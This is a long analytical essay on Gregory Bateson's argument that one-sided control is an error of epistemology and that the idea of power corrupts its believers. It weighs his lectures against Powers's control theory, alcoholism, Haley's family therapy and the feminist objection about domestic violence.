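# Gregory Bateson on power and unilateral control as errors of epistemology

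## What Bateson claimed and where he claimed it

Gregory Bateson (1904–1980) was an English anthropologist and an early contributor to cybernetics, the study of systems that steer themselves by feedback. He argued that no part of a self-correcting system can control the rest of it one-sidedly, because whatever the part does comes back to affect it. In his view, people who think they have such control over a nation, a family, a landscape or their own drinking are mistaken about what kind of world they live in. He thought this mistake was dangerous, and it led him to revise the saying that power corrupts. In 1969 he said that the idea of power corrupts, and that it most quickly corrupts the people who believe in it.

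Bateson spread the argument across lectures, conference papers and a piece of legislative testimony from 1966 to 1971. He collected these with older essays in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972).

### From New Guinea to cybernetics

Bateson was the son of William Bateson, one of the founders of genetics, and took a degree in natural sciences at Cambridge before he turned to anthropology. His fieldwork among the Iatmul of New Guinea, which began in 1929, gave him the subject of his first book, *Naven* (1936), and a lasting interest in how two parties can drive each other to extremes. In a symmetrical relationship, each side responds with more of the same behaviour, as boxers do, or nations in an arms race. In a complementary relationship, each side responds with different behaviour that fits the other's, as when one person depends on another who cares for them. Both kinds can escalate, and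 he later wrote that the escalation is always more powerful than the people caught in it.

Bateson used cybernetics to ask why some escalations stop. He encountered it at the Macy conferences, interdisciplinary meetings held in New York between 1946 and 1953. The anthropologist Samuel Gerald Collins notes that Bateson and Margaret Mead, his collaborator in Bali, attended every one. Bateson came to consider the Treaty of Versailles and the arrival of cybernetics the two most important historical events of his lifetime. From the late 1940s he applied cybernetic ideas to psychiatry. He worked with alcoholic patients at a veterans' hospital in Palo Alto and, with colleagues, on a theory of schizophrenia that focused on disturbed communication within families. He later studied animal behaviour and ecology. He never held a regular post in an anthropology department.

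The anthropologists Robert Levy and Roy Rappaport, in their obituary *Gregory Bateson (1904-1980)* (1982, online from the Institute for Intercultural Studies), trace his distrust of simple cause and effect to his early interest in form and communication. Bateson held that an explanation too simple for the events it covers is dangerous as well as false, because people act on it. They write that in his morality "ignorance was responsible for evil". This partly explains why he wrote about control as a question of knowledge, when most critics of power would have written about justice.

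### Circuits, minds and premises

Feedback occurs when the effect of an action returns to influence whatever produced it. Bateson's stock example is the governor of a steam engine, which keeps the engine's speed steady by adjusting its fuel supply. Two weighted balls spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, they swing further apart and reduce the fuel supply, and when it slows, they drop and increase it. The speed therefore stays close to a chosen value, called the setting or bias. A house thermostat works in the same way. The weather makes the room warmer or cooler but doesn't change the setting, which someone has to adjust at the thermostat.

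Here the causes run in a ring. Speed affects the balls, the balls affect the fuel, and the fuel affects the speed. In this circular causation, each part is affected by the results of its own earlier behaviour. Bateson used "lineal" for a chain of causes that does not return to its starting point, as when one billiard ball knocks another into a pocket. A ring corrects itself only if it contains an odd number of links at which more of one thing produces less of the next, since two such links cancel out. Otherwise, each trip round the ring adds to the last, and the result is runaway.

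Bateson saw the potential for runaway growth everywhere in nature. Every species that lasts can produce more young than it needs to replace itself, so an oak wood with a thousand species stays balanced only because they check one another. If the thrushes are killed off, some other populations will grow exponentially until something else stops them. They may run out of food, leaving half-starved survivors on overgrazed ground.

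Bateson used the word "mind" for any system of closed circuits that responds to differences and corrects itself by trial and error. A kicked stone moves with the energy of the kick, but a kicked dog moves with its own energy because it has registered a difference. Even an absence can have effects in such a system, as when a letter that nobody wrote draws an angry reply. When a man fells a tree, each stroke of the axe depends on the shape of the cut left by the previous stroke, so the correcting circuit runs through tree, eyes, brain, muscles, axe and back to the tree. Bateson concluded that mind need not end at the skin, and he was willing to attribute it to a redwood forest or a coral reef. A reader can reject this use of the word and still follow his case against control, which depends on the circuits.

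"Epistemology" usually means the theory of knowledge, but Bateson used it for the mostly unconscious premises about what the world is and how we know it that govern how a person or culture acts. He included questions of what exists because he thought the two were inseparable in living people. What we believe about the world shapes what we notice and do, which in turn reinforces the belief. He also held that such premises can be false, a strong claim for an anthropologist of his generation. As the obituary from the Institute for Intercultural Studies notes, cultural relativism has trouble allowing for error. Bateson allowed for it by asking how a culture's premises fit it to the larger systems that support it. An epistemological error is a false premise of this kind, and it may work for a long time before it fails.

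The error that worried Bateson most grows out of conscious purpose, which means planning the shortest route to a wanted result and attending only to what bears on that result. Someone who wants D, and sees that B leads to C and C to D, does B. If the causes actually form a circuit, the planner has seen only part of it and missed how the effects feed back. Phillip Guddemi describes the warning similarly in *Conscious Purpose in 2010*: purpose distorts perception and hides the systemic nature of both self and environment. Bateson acknowledged that purposive thinking gets results. He said medicine had found some very valuable tricks, including the polio vaccine, but had learned little about the body as a self-correcting whole.

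### An error that outlasts knowing better

Bateson used an illusion devised by Adelbert Ames, an American vision researcher, to explain how nearly everyone could hold a false belief without noticing that it was false. Bateson had tried the illusion himself in about 1943.

Ames put a pack of cigarettes on a spike about three feet from the viewer and a book of matches on another six feet away. Looking down at the table, the viewer judged sizes and distances correctly. Ames then had the viewer bend and look through a hole in an upright plank, with only one eye and no view from above. Everything still looked right. Finally he suggested sliding the plank sideways to get parallax, the shift of near things against far ones as the head moves. At once the matches seemed to be three feet away and half their real size, and the cigarettes six feet away and twice their real size.

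The plank worked a hidden lever, which made the nearer object, the cigarettes, move with the viewer and left the farther one behind. An object that keeps pace with a moving head is normally far away, so the viewer's brain placed the cigarettes at the greater distance. Because their image on the retina stayed the same size, doubling their apparent distance would double their apparent size. The viewer makes this calculation involuntarily and cannot stop it. Bateson said in 1969 that he had worked since 1943 to live by what the experiment taught him, and did not think he had succeeded.

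The illusion is experimental evidence that an unconscious premise can survive correct information, but it does not show that any particular belief about power is such a premise. Ames had to rig the table to produce the illusion, because the rule that links parallax to distance is right almost everywhere. A viewer can also find the mistake in a moment by walking round to the side, whereas somebody who wonders whether he really controls a firm or a family has no such simple check. Levy and Rappaport report a complaint that Bateson moved straight from very abstract principles to examples, joining them by analogy, with little in between. They defend this as a deliberate method, but it means that his examples often illustrate a claim without testing it.

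### Four claims

Bateson tends to run four claims together, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

Bateson claims that no part of a self-correcting system controls the whole. He applies this to engines, families and states, and to Goebbels, who needed constant reports on the public he meant to direct. His confidence varies. In 1969 he said that perhaps there is no such thing as unilateral power. By 1971 he was saying "we know" that no part of such a system can have unilateral control over the remainder "or over any other part". The last phrase makes the claim much broader, since one part might control another without controlling the whole.

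He also concedes that when everybody believes in the myth of such control, it is "to that extent self-validating". If I believe that somebody must be on top, and suppose that my neighbours believe it too, it makes sense for me to arm, and my weapons then give them reason to believe it. This explains why experience so rarely corrects the error. But it also weakens his position, because where everyone obeys the man they take to be powerful, the word "power" describes a real feature of their lives, even if the influence never runs only one way.

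Bateson's claim about corruption is psychological. "They say that power corrupts; but this, I suspect, is nonsense," he told his audience in 1969, and he blamed the idea of power instead. He added that those who believe in power will want it most, and that democracies tend to give it to the people who hunger for it while letting everyone else avoid it. This second mechanism could produce corrupt rulers even if the idea of power corrupted nobody, because the wrong people would have sought power in the first place. Bateson offered no cases in that passage that would distinguish the two mechanisms.

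Bateson's last claim was that technology makes the error lethal. People with weak tools can believe they are masters of nature and do limited damage. His main example was DDT. Its discoverer won a Nobel Prize for it, and it saved people from malaria. By 1950 scientists knew that it poisoned many other animals, but by then industry was committed to making it, the target insects were becoming immune, and the creatures that ate those insects were dying. In 1970 Bateson thought it reasonably certain that fish-eating birds and birds of prey were doomed, but many of their populations recovered after governments restricted DDT. The restrictions were a fairly narrow, purposive measure, and they did more good than his argument would suggest.

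### The texts in order

*Steps* gives the wrong date for Bateson's lecture "Conscious Purpose versus Nature". A footnote places it in August 1968, at the London congress on the Dialectics of Liberation, a two-week gathering of radical intellectuals. The historian Benjamin Serby (2024), in *A Setting Where Things Can Happen*, dates it to the morning of Monday 17 July 1967. Villon Films' archive listing, *Dialectics Of Liberation*, has a transcript under the same date, and the Roundhouse, which hosted the congress, dates the event to 15–30 July 1967 on its page *The Dialectics of Liberation*. The footnote may confuse the lecture with the printed collection, *Dialectics of Liberation* (1968), from which *Steps* reprints the text. The lecture therefore came a year before the Austrian conference paper on the same theme, not a month after it. According to Serby, the collection's editors condensed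 and touched up the talks, so the printed wording may differ slightly from what the audience heard.

With that correction, the order is as follows.

- 21 April 1966: "From Versailles to Cybernetics", a lecture at Sacramento State College. Bateson compares a society's attitudes to the setting of a thermostat, and hopes that cybernetics may offer a means of changing "our philosophy of control".
- 17 July 1967: "Conscious Purpose versus Nature", London. He tells a congress much concerned with liberation that politicians in power and those in protest are equally ignorant of how systems work, and states flatly that the part can never control the whole.
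- July 1968: "Effects of Conscious Purpose on Human Adaptation", a position paper for a conference he chaired in Austria. In twenty numbered points he traces the error to the way purpose selects what reaches consciousness, and adds that companies, parties and nations expect their members to think only of the organisation's purposes.
- 1969: "Pathologies of Epistemology", a talk at a mental health conference in Hawaii. It contains the Ames illusion, the remark about the idea of power and the account of power as a self-validating myth.
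- 9 January 1970: "Form, Substance, and Difference", a memorial lecture for Alfred Korzybski, the founder of general semantics. Bateson argues that what survives in evolution is the organism together with its environment, and admits that when he cuts down a tree he still thinks "Gregory Bateson" is doing it.
- March 1970: "The Roots of Ecological Crisis", testimony to a committee of the Hawaii State Senate. It blames technology, population growth and wrong ideas, including the idea that we can and must control the environment unilaterally, and holds that correcting any one of the three would save us.
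- October 1970: "Ecology and Flexibility in Urban Civilization", written for a conference with New York City planners and revised afterwards. Here the critic of control asks for some: planners must protect a society's spare capacity for change from everyone who would use it up, and on this their recommendations "must be tyrannical".
- 1971: "The Cybernetics of 'Self'", in the journal *Psychiatry*. Bateson gives his most technical case against one-sided control and applies it to the alcoholic's fight with the bottle.

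## Whether any part of a system can control the whole

Bateson makes his most careful case against one-sided control in about two pages of "The Cybernetics of 'Self'", an essay on alcoholism reprinted in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (Bateson, 1972). He uses the governor of a steam engine as his example, but he meant the conclusion to apply to every self-correcting system, including societies.

### The governor as a sense organ

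Bateson thought "governor" was a misnomer if people take it to mean that the device rules the engine. He called it essentially a sense organ, because it only registers how far the engine's speed is from the set speed and passes that difference on. The engine's speed determines what the governor does at every moment.

The governor's earlier behaviour also affects it, but only after a delay, because a change in fuel must change the engine's speed before the balls can move. Its current behaviour therefore depends partly on its behaviour one full circuit earlier, which Bateson described as a simple kind of memory.

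Finally, Bateson considered whether the engine settles, swings back and forth or runs away. This depends on the combined effect of all the links in the circuit and on the time a signal takes to travel round it, and the governor controls neither of these. He added that a human governor in a social system works under the same limits. Information from the system controls him, and he has to adapt to its delays and to the effects of his own earlier actions. So no part of such a system can have unilateral control over the whole.

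If unilateral control means determining what the rest of a system does while nothing in the system determines you in return, this conclusion follows from the closed circuit alone. The step about stability matters because it explains how a part that responds to everything it senses can still wreck the system, through causes it cannot alter.

### Goebbels and his reports

Bateson had made the social case two years earlier, in his 1969 talk in Hawaii. He argued that Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, could not control German public opinion because he needed spies, legmen or opinion polls to learn what Germans were thinking. Goebbels then had to adjust his message to fit their reports, and find out how the public responded to the new version. Bateson also told his listeners that the idea that he could teach them one-sidedly came from the same premise, and asked them to notice that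 he stood while they sat.

Another essay in *Steps*, on levels of learning, treats dominance similarly. It represents an exchange between two people, A and B, as a string of acts, a₁ b₁ a₂ b₂ a₃ and so on. Any of A's acts may be a stimulus for B's next act, a response to B's last one, or a reward for it. Saying that A dominates B means that both divide the string into units in which A gives an order, B obeys and A rewards the obedience. They could divide it at other points, and Bateson remarks that a command can closely resemble a cry for help.

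In the same essay, Bateson says that a way of dividing up events is neither true nor false, like a picture someone sees in an inkblot. If "I lead and they follow" is only a way of dividing up events, it can't be the false premise he elsewhere takes it to be. To call it an error, he needs a test that doesn't depend on how the parties read their exchange. Engineers use such a test when they disturb a variable and check whether it returns to its old value.

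### Holding a value steady

William T. Powers, an American engineer who worked outside universities, built control systems for a living and based a theory of behaviour on them. The American Society of Cybernetics' *Continuing the Conversation* (1985) began as a newsletter on Bateson's ideas and devoted its winter 1986 issue to Powers's theory. He and Bateson never argued directly. Bateson died in 1980, and his archivist, Rodney Donaldson, reported that Bateson had not known Powers's work, except perhaps from conversations with Donaldson. Powers was answering behaviourists and other cyberneticists, so the objection to the governor argument is an inference from his general account of control.

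Powers defined control by its result. Something inside the controller specifies an amount A* of a perceived quantity A, and the controller acts on the difference between A* and A. It controls A if its actions, added to all the outside disturbances, keep A near A*. In a letter to Larry Richards, the society's president, Powers described a chart recorder that positions its pen with a motor. Anyone who tried to move the pen between finger and thumb would be convinced it was stuck, because the motor pushes back against errors too small to feel. With the power off, the pen moves easily. He also described a disk drive that positioned heads weighing three or four pounds to within 0.002 inch. It continued to do so after a workman accidentally tilted the cabinet into a hole in the floor, without its users ever noticing.

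Like the governor, these machines depend on information from the thing they control to hold it steady. If the wire that carries the pen's position is cut, the motor can no longer resist a push. So a part can fix the value of a variable while receiving information about it, and it needs that information when nobody can predict the disturbances. Bateson was right that the engine's speed determines what the governor does, but that is no reason to deny that the governor controls the speed.

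A system that controls one variable must let another vary. In Powers's formula, control regulates input, not output. Under a changing load, a good governor keeps the speed (its input) near 100 by letting the fuel (its output) vary with the load, so it cannot fix the fuel as well. Bateson illustrated this pattern in "Ecology and Flexibility in Urban Civilization" with an acrobat on a high wire, who must be free to move his arms to stay on.

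On this account, the fact that Goebbels trimmed his message does not show whether he controlled public opinion. If he changed his wording from week to week and opinion moved to where he wanted it, he controlled it in the sense in which a governor controls speed, but if he changed his aims until they matched what Germans already thought, opinion controlled him. To tell which happened, a historian would need to know what Goebbels wanted, what he said and what the public came to believe, and Bateson mentioned only Goebbels's need for reports.

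### One governor, two engines

Some arithmetic shows which part of Bateson's argument is convincing. An engine runs at its set speed of 100 until a heavier load slows it to 80. Let *e* be the error, the speed minus the setting, so *e* = −20. At each step the governor responds to the error by changing the fuel, which changes the speed by −*ke*. The new error is therefore (1 − *k*)*e*.

| Step | Error if *k* = 0.5 | Speed | Error if *k* = 2.5 | Speed |
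|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 80 | −20 | 80 |
| 1 | −10 | 90 | +30 | 130 |
| 2 | −5 | 95 | −45 | 55 |
| 3 | −2.5 | 97.5 | +67.5 | 167.5 |

The error shrinks whenever *k* is between 0 and 2. With *k* = 0.5, it halves at each step. Between 1 and 2, the engine overshoots the setting but still returns to it, and at exactly 2 its speed swings between 80 and 120 for ever. With *k* = 2.5, the governor pushes in the right direction every time, but it overshoots by more than the error it was correcting, so the swings in speed keep growing.

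The number *k* depends on the engine as well as the governor. It is the product of how far the governor's balls move for a given change of speed, how much that movement changes the fuel, and how much speed the engine gains from the fuel in one step. If the governor that gave *k* = 0.5 is fitted to an engine five times as responsive to fuel, *k* becomes 2.5, and the governor wrecks the engine even though it responds to changes of speed exactly as before. In this sense, as Bateson said, a governor has no control over the conditions of stability.

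Powers would have objected to modelling control in steps. He told Richards that control is a simultaneous interaction, which should be described with differential equations rather than as a sequence of events. If the correction acts without delay, the error follows *de/dt* = −*ke*, where *k* is the strength of the correction, and dies away for every positive *k*. If the correction lags the error by a time *T*, the equation becomes *de/dt* = −*ke*(*t* − *T*), and the error dies away only if *kT* is less than π/2. In this simple case the delay makes strong correction dangerous, which supports Bateson's emphasis on the time a signal takes to go round.

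A governor can't guarantee its own success, but many succeed. An engineer who knows the delay and the responsiveness of the engine can use the same results to choose a governor that will hold the speed, with room to spare. Powers remarked that if the output device of a control system doubled its sensitivity, an observer would probably see no difference in the behaviour. In the example, doubling *k* from 0.5 to 1 even improves control, because the engine then recovers in a single step.

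### When the other parts have aims

Michael Yocum, a psychotherapist who admired Powers's book *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), took Bateson's side in the American Society of Cybernetics newsletter. To Yocum, Powers seemed to be saying that behaviour controls perception without adding that perception also controls behaviour. Yocum wrote that control is "partial and ultimately reciprocal" all round the circle, and that "influence" might be a better word for it.

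Powers's wife, Mary, replied by quoting a draft in which he argued that people change their actions to restore a disturbed perception, but the inanimate world does nothing to restore disturbed actions. Philip Runkel, an education researcher who also defended Powers, argued instead that each feature of the loop controls a later one, all the way around, and that Powers could hardly disagree. Mary Powers's argument is stronger, at least for engines. If "control" covers every causal effect, the word no longer distinguishes a speed that returns to 100 from a fuel supply that doesn't return to any particular value.

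Between people the difference is less clear, because the other party also has values to defend. In a passage from the 1973 book that Yocum quoted, Powers says that control of other people's behaviour "is not possible", since nobody can get inside another person's brain to operate its control systems. Powers therefore came close to agreeing with Bateson about people, but their reasons differed. Bateson thought the return path was enough to rule out one-sided control, while Powers argued that outsiders cannot set a person's aims.

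Powers's own example was a parent who rewards a child with chocolate syrup and thinks the syrup causes the good behaviour. Powers argued that the child behaves well to get syrup, and is using the parent. The psychiatrist Roger Pitman answered in the American Society of Cybernetics newsletter that both descriptions are correct. The whole family can see that the child picks up his toys more often, so the parent has brought the child's behaviour closer to what the parent wanted, and the child has brought the supply of syrup closer to what he wanted. Pitman added that the habit may outlast the reward, in which case the parent has given the child a new aim.

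I find no room for Pitman's case in Powers's "not possible".

It also counts against Bateson's 1971 claim that no part can control "any other part", unless that claim depends entirely on the word "unilateral". Force is another difficulty. Someone who grips the recorder's pen hard enough will overpower its motor, and a jailer can hold a prisoner without operating the prisoner's brain. Such cases therefore matter to the family therapist Jay Haley's dispute with Bateson and to the objection from family violence.

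### Who moves the dial

Bateson's thermostat in the 1966 lecture at first looks like a counterexample to his own view, because the dial sets the temperature around which the room fluctuates, and the room doesn't affect the dial.

The lecture also contains a reply, which is that whoever moves the dial does so because the house has been too cold for a week. If we count the occupant as part of the system, the setting itself depends on the house through a slower feedback circuit. Bateson could make the same argument about any controller, including an engine's governor, since the engineer behind it has watched other engines run out of control.

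Widening the system saves the claim but removes most of its content. A wide enough system will almost always include a return path, so the claim then means only that every controller is influenced by something. That is true, and worth saying to people who forget it. But the occupant of a cold house still chooses whether to heat it to 18 or 22 degrees, and two occupants with different tastes will keep the same house at different temperatures. Every tyrant receives reports, so the weak claim is also compatible with any degree of domination.

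Bateson's historical example in the lecture shows the difference between changing a setting and controlling what follows. Germany surrendered on the promise of soft terms, and the Treaty of Versailles broke that promise. He believed that this deceit changed attitudes on all sides for generations and led fairly directly to the Second World War. In his account, the four men who drew up the treaty changed the setting of a whole civilisation, but they did not intend to cause a second war. Historians dispute such a direct link between the treaty and the war, but people can clearly have a vast effect on a system without controlling it.

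### The planner's authority

In "Ecology and Flexibility", Bateson advised planners but did not tell them to give up control. Following the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, he described a society as a set of linked variables, each with an upper and a lower limit beyond which come discomfort, pathology and finally death. Flexibility is the uncommitted room for change between those limits. A variable stuck near its limit keeps the others from changing, so the loss of flexibility spreads. For instance, an overpopulated society looks for more food, roads and houses, which make overpopulation more comfortable and so let the underlying problem grow.

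Bateson wanted planners to protect this spare capacity with "tyrannical" recommendations. He wanted them to "exert authority" in the same way over irreplaceable resources, and wrote that the escalating parts of the civilisation "must be controlled". He thought such a planner less tyrannical than most welfare planners, who tend to add laws. He wanted education, not law, to stabilise a society's basic principles, and suggested that encouraging people to use their freedoms might work better than prohibiting encroachments on them.

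Bateson also warned planners against relying on a single pathway. People eat from appetite, habit and social convention. If only low blood sugar made them eat, any fault in that pathway would kill them. Planners and engineers make things that meet a need much more directly, and he thought this made their products less viable.

The planner remains inside the system. Plans for a great city pass through hundreds of people and dozens of committees over ten to thirty years, and the planner's ideas become part of the ecology he is planning for. The passage is therefore consistent with the claim that every controller is influenced, but it shows that Bateson did not think this claim was an objection to control as such. A planner who watches a society's spare capacity and acts to keep it from running out is acting as a governor, and Bateson wanted him to succeed. Bateson didn't say who would correct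 a planner whose *k* was too high.

### One variable, the whole, and one side

Much of the disagreement comes from using "control" to mean control of a variable, control of a whole system, and one-sided control. Control of a variable is common, and anyone can test for it by disturbing the variable and watching whether it returns. Governors and chart recorders control variables within limits of load and delay, and people sometimes control each other's conduct in this sense.

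To control a whole system, a part would have to hold all the important variables at chosen values. Bateson thought this impossible, and a part's limited range of responses is a better reason for thinking so than the closed circuit he described. A governor can adjust only the fuel, so it can hold one quantity but cannot also hold the boiler pressure at whatever value somebody wants. Ashby's law of requisite variety states the general rule that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. Powers, in the American Society of Cybernetics newsletter, called the law a clumsy statement of something that follows trivially from control theory, but he agreed that it follows. A minister with a few policy instruments has far too few responses to control a population of millions.

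One-sided control requires a part that affects the rest of the system without being affected by it. An engineer can create such a part in an engine by disconnecting the governor and fixing the fuel valve in place. The valve still affects the engine's speed but no longer responds to it, so when the next heavy load slows the engine from 100 to 80, the speed stays at 80.

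## Whether the idea of power corrupts those who believe in it

Bateson's claim about corruption needs its own evidence about what believing in power does to people, because it is independent of his argument about governors. A ruler might control a good deal and still become worse through believing that he controls everything. Or control might be impossible and the belief in it harmless, as many mistaken beliefs are.

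### The wording of 1969

The passage comes near the end of "Pathologies of Epistemology". Just before it, Bateson describes what believers in control do when they don't get what they want. They look for somebody to blame and put him in a jail or a mental hospital, "according to taste". If they can't find anyone, they blame the system, and they also arm themselves.

Bateson replaces the old saying with "the idea of power corrupts", then immediately writes, "Power corrupts most rapidly those who believe in it". In the second statement, power itself is again the cause of corruption, and belief only speeds it up.

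The two sentences imply different predictions. If the idea of power corrupts, it should harm even believers who have no power, and rulers who don't believe in it should be safe. If power corrupts believers fastest, it should also corrupt rulers who don't believe in it, but more slowly. Bateson did not choose between these claims or define "corrupt". Judging from the lines about jails and weapons, he seems to have meant a habit of responding to failure with blame and more force.

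Bateson called the myth of power self-validating, but he also called it "epistemological lunacy", and it is not obvious how a belief can be both. He treats power like witchcraft. Belief in witches sent people to their deaths, but that did not make it true. A banknote, however, really will buy bread as long as enough people expect it to. A general whose soldiers obey because each expects the others to obey is more like the banknote, since his orders do move the army. It is still false that he carries the power inside him and would keep it if the soldiers' expectations changed.

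Bateson's essay on levels of learning suggests why failure might not end the belief in power. An animal that gets a reward every time soon gives up when the rewards stop. One that gets a reward only now and then keeps trying, because it has learned that a failure doesn't mean it did the wrong thing. Bateson's examples include a gambler at a slot machine. A manager who sometimes gets his way by pushing harder could learn the same lesson, and would then take each failure as a reason to push again.

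### The drinker and the bottle

Bateson worked out one case, alcoholism, at length in "The Cybernetics of 'Self'". The drinker's friends tell him to be strong and resist temptation, and when sober he agrees. He thinks he ought to be the captain of his soul, a phrase from a Victorian poem that members of Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) quote mockingly. Bateson called this attitude pride, by which he meant pride in "I can" rather than in anything the drinker has done.

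This pride sets up a symmetrical fight between the drinker's will and the bottle, which needs a strong opponent. In an arms race, a nation that judges its rival to be weaker relaxes its efforts. In the same way, a drinker who has stayed sober for a while loses the challenge that kept him sober. He now finds that challenge in risking a single drink, so he takes one to prove that he can, and ends up on a binge. This is the best illustration I can think of in Bateson's work of a premise that holds for a time and then fails.

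Getting drunk ends the fight, and the drinker stops measuring himself against other people and feels part of the company again. Bateson therefore saw intoxication as a partial correction of an error in the sober life. The cycle may repeat until the drinker "hits bottom", which Bateson compared to the panic of a driver who presses what he knows is the brake and feels the car go faster.

In AA's first step, members admit that they are powerless over alcohol and that their lives have become unmanageable. Bateson saw this admission as correcting a false premise, though people usually see it as surrender. The drinker stops picturing a self that stands outside his drinking and controls it. The second step refers to "a Power greater than ourselves", and Bateson added that this Power neither rewards nor punishes. The member relates to it as a part does to a whole.

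Bateson set limits to the theory. He thought some alcoholics might follow a different logic, and he was almost certain that addiction in other cultures does. He left out people who drink to dull grief or pain. He did not think that AA had found the only right way to live, or that all human relationships should be complementary. He insisted on a complementary relationship only between a person and the larger system.

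Bateson's evidence was thin. He worked intensively for about two years, between 1949 and 1952, with a small number of alcoholic patients at the Palo Alto veterans' hospital. Most were also diagnosed with schizophrenia, and several belonged to AA. "I fear that I helped them not at all," he wrote. Otherwise he relied largely on AA's own publications. AA tended to explain a relapse by saying that the drinker had not yet hit bottom, a claim that no relapse could disprove. When Bateson argued that drunkenness relieves the drinker of rivalry, he admitted that direct data were scarce and relied on songs and stories.

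Later research gives Bateson only partial support. John Kelly and colleagues (2012) analysed data from a large American trial of alcohol treatments and found that AA helped mainly by changing whom people spent time with and by raising their confidence that they could stay sober in social situations. That confidence looks somewhat like the "I can" that Bateson thought fatal, although it may be a calmer version that doesn't need an opponent.

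The case also concerns control of oneself. It makes plausible the idea that a belief in control can trap someone in a fight he keeps losing. It doesn't show that the belief makes anyone cruel or dishonest towards other people, which is what people usually mean when they say that power corrupts.

### Power and horsepower

Bateson returned to the subject in 1974, in notes for a conference on Robert Moses, the planner who rebuilt much of New York for cars. Guddemi (1996), in *Anthropology of Power*, reproduced the notes from the magazine *CoEvolution Quarterly*. They contain Bateson's fullest criticism of the word "power", which he called a "functioning falsehood". He held that metaphors from the physical world of forces and energy explain nothing about a world of information, purpose and meaning.

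He then listed things the word "power" might mean. One person sits at a bottleneck and decides what information to pass on. Another decides who gets rewards and punishments, or what deserves them. Others control the flow of goods and services. None of these resembles energy per hour, and they don't add up to a single quantity. In a court of law the judge, the jury, the attorneys, the defendant and the policeman at the door each have a different sort of power, and Bateson thought every system depends on such differences. So it may make no sense to ask which of them has the most power. Even if A has more than B, and B has more than C, it doesn't follow that A has more than C.

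From this he derived an explanation of corruption that he had not given in 1969. Mammals need the right amount of protein, oxygen or warmth, and too much of any of them is toxic. Horsepower has no such limit, so people who think of their standing as something like horsepower never have a reason to stop seeking more. Bateson suggested that they want confirmation that they matter to the system, but fame or a fortune can confirm only a limited truth, and their hunger for more confirmation then grows out of control.

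The history of the word "power" doesn't support Bateson. English speakers talked about the power of kings centuries before James Watt rated engines in horsepower, so physics took the word from ordinary life. In 1651 Thomas Hobbes wrote of mankind's "perpetual and restless desire" for power after power. He thought people can't secure what they have without acquiring more, and that need would drive even a ruler who understood feedback perfectly and knew he couldn't control the whole system.

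The argument from comparison is also weaker than it looks. Bateson observed that skill in games isn't transitive either, since a team may beat the champions and lose to a team that the champions beat, yet nobody concludes from this that skill is a myth. His list shows that "power" covers several things that people often confuse, which is a good reason to specify which one we mean. But someone who decides whether another person eats holds one of the positions on the list, whatever we call that position.

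In 1978 Bateson, then a regent of the University of California, applied the argument to his own institution. In the memorandum "Time Is Out of Joint", which he printed as an appendix to *Mind and Nature*, he told his fellow regents that the students of the 1960s had been right to think something was wrong with their education but had misidentified the problem. They had fought for power and representation and had largely won, and a student now sat on the board, but he thought the teaching was as obsolete as before. This is the nearest he came to a test case, but the teaching may also have stayed the same because one seat on a board isn't much power.

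Bateson also softens the claim in the memorandum, because he blames the myth more than power, which leaves room for power itself to do some harm. The 1974 notes contain a similar hedge, that the myth perhaps corrupts more than political success does. Elsewhere in the memorandum, he complains that when adversaries fight over a decision, their relative "strength" is likely to settle it whatever the merits of their arguments. He put "strength" in quotation marks, but his complaint makes sense only if the word refers to something.

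### Haley's families

Jay Haley joined Bateson's research group in Palo Alto in the 1950s and helped write its theory of schizophrenia, but he and Bateson drew opposite lessons from the same families. In *Strategies of Psychotherapy* (1963), Haley argued that every message between two people also conveys what kind of relationship they have, so they always face the question of who gets to define it. They can't avoid the question, because refusing to define a relationship is also a way of defining it.

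One of Haley's examples was a woman whose anxiety attacks kept her husband at home every evening. He could neither refuse to stay nor complain that she was controlling him, because it was the anxiety that kept him in. Haley concluded that a symptom can be a tactic that nobody, including the patient, has to acknowledge. In *Problem-Solving Therapy* (1976) he added that families have hierarchies, like other organisations, and that trouble follows when a parent or grandparent secretly sides with a child against another adult. A therapist who ignores the hierarchy will end up taking somebody's side without noticing. Therapists influence their clients whatever they do, so Haley thought they should take responsibility for doing it well.

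In comments published in 1976 on Haley's history of the research project, Bateson wrote that Haley had passed too lightly over a real difference between them. Haley thought power was a valid metaphor for human relations, while Bateson held that the myth of power always corrupts, because it proposes a false epistemology. This is his least qualified statement of the claim. The family therapist Hugh Palmer (2024), in *Gregory Bateson, Fourfold Vision and the Myth of Power*, quotes a more personal letter, in which Bateson recalls the "bitterness and agony" of failing to get his point across. "I guess you thought that every move I made was a 'power' play," he told Haley.

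Haley's example is compatible with part of Bateson's view. The wife has her husband at home only as long as she stays ill, so the arrangement binds them both. But she also determines where he spends his evenings, and a description of only their mutual influence would leave this out.

Bateson's own account of therapy is also fairly close to Haley's. In the essay on learning he says that a therapist may confront the patient's premises with the therapist's own, get the patient to act in ways that expose them, or induce an exaggerated version of them. The therapist must also block the patient's loopholes for escape. Palmer, drawing on David Lipset's biography, portrays Bateson as an intuitive and gentle questioner who disliked directly influencing his patients. That portrait may well be accurate, but the methods Bateson describes are still meant to change the patient.

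The quarrel produced one possible example of the idea of power corrupting those who believe in it. According to Palmer, Keeney and Keeney argued in 2012 that family therapy's early embrace of the power metaphor led to practices that valued competition and manipulation. If they are right, the idea changed how its believers behaved, as Bateson predicted. But Bradford Keeney was a committed follower of Bateson, and supporting the charge would require comparing how therapists who used the metaphor and those who didn't treated their clients.

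### Violence and circular explanation

In the 1980s feminist therapists raised a more serious objection. Suppose a man hits his wife, she withdraws, and he feels abandoned and hits her again. Each step in this account may be accurate, but it treats hitting and withdrawing as equal parts of a pattern. A therapist who asks the couple to change that pattern is asking the woman to help stop something the man could stop by himself.

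Palmer traces the objection to Virginia Goldner (1985) and to MacKinnon and Miller (1987). They argued that therapists who deny the reality of power also deny the suffering of people oppressed by violence or coercion. Such therapists may seem to side with the abuser, or may treat the victim as equally responsible for the abuse. Flaskas and Humphreys, in *Theorizing about power* (1993), added that Bateson's legacy had led the field to censor the concept. If one-sided power is an error and talking about it is toxic, nobody has reason to study it. They instead recommended the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who treated power as a relation that people can examine in particular settings and can resist.

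Violence also exposes a gap in Bateson's objection to borrowing terms from physics. He thought talk of forces was misleading for living things because a kicked dog, unlike a kicked stone, responds with its own energy. But a man who pins his wife against a wall is treating her more like the stone, and the force he uses is literal. The next time, he may only need to raise his hand. That gesture is a message in Bateson's sense, but it works because he pinned her before.

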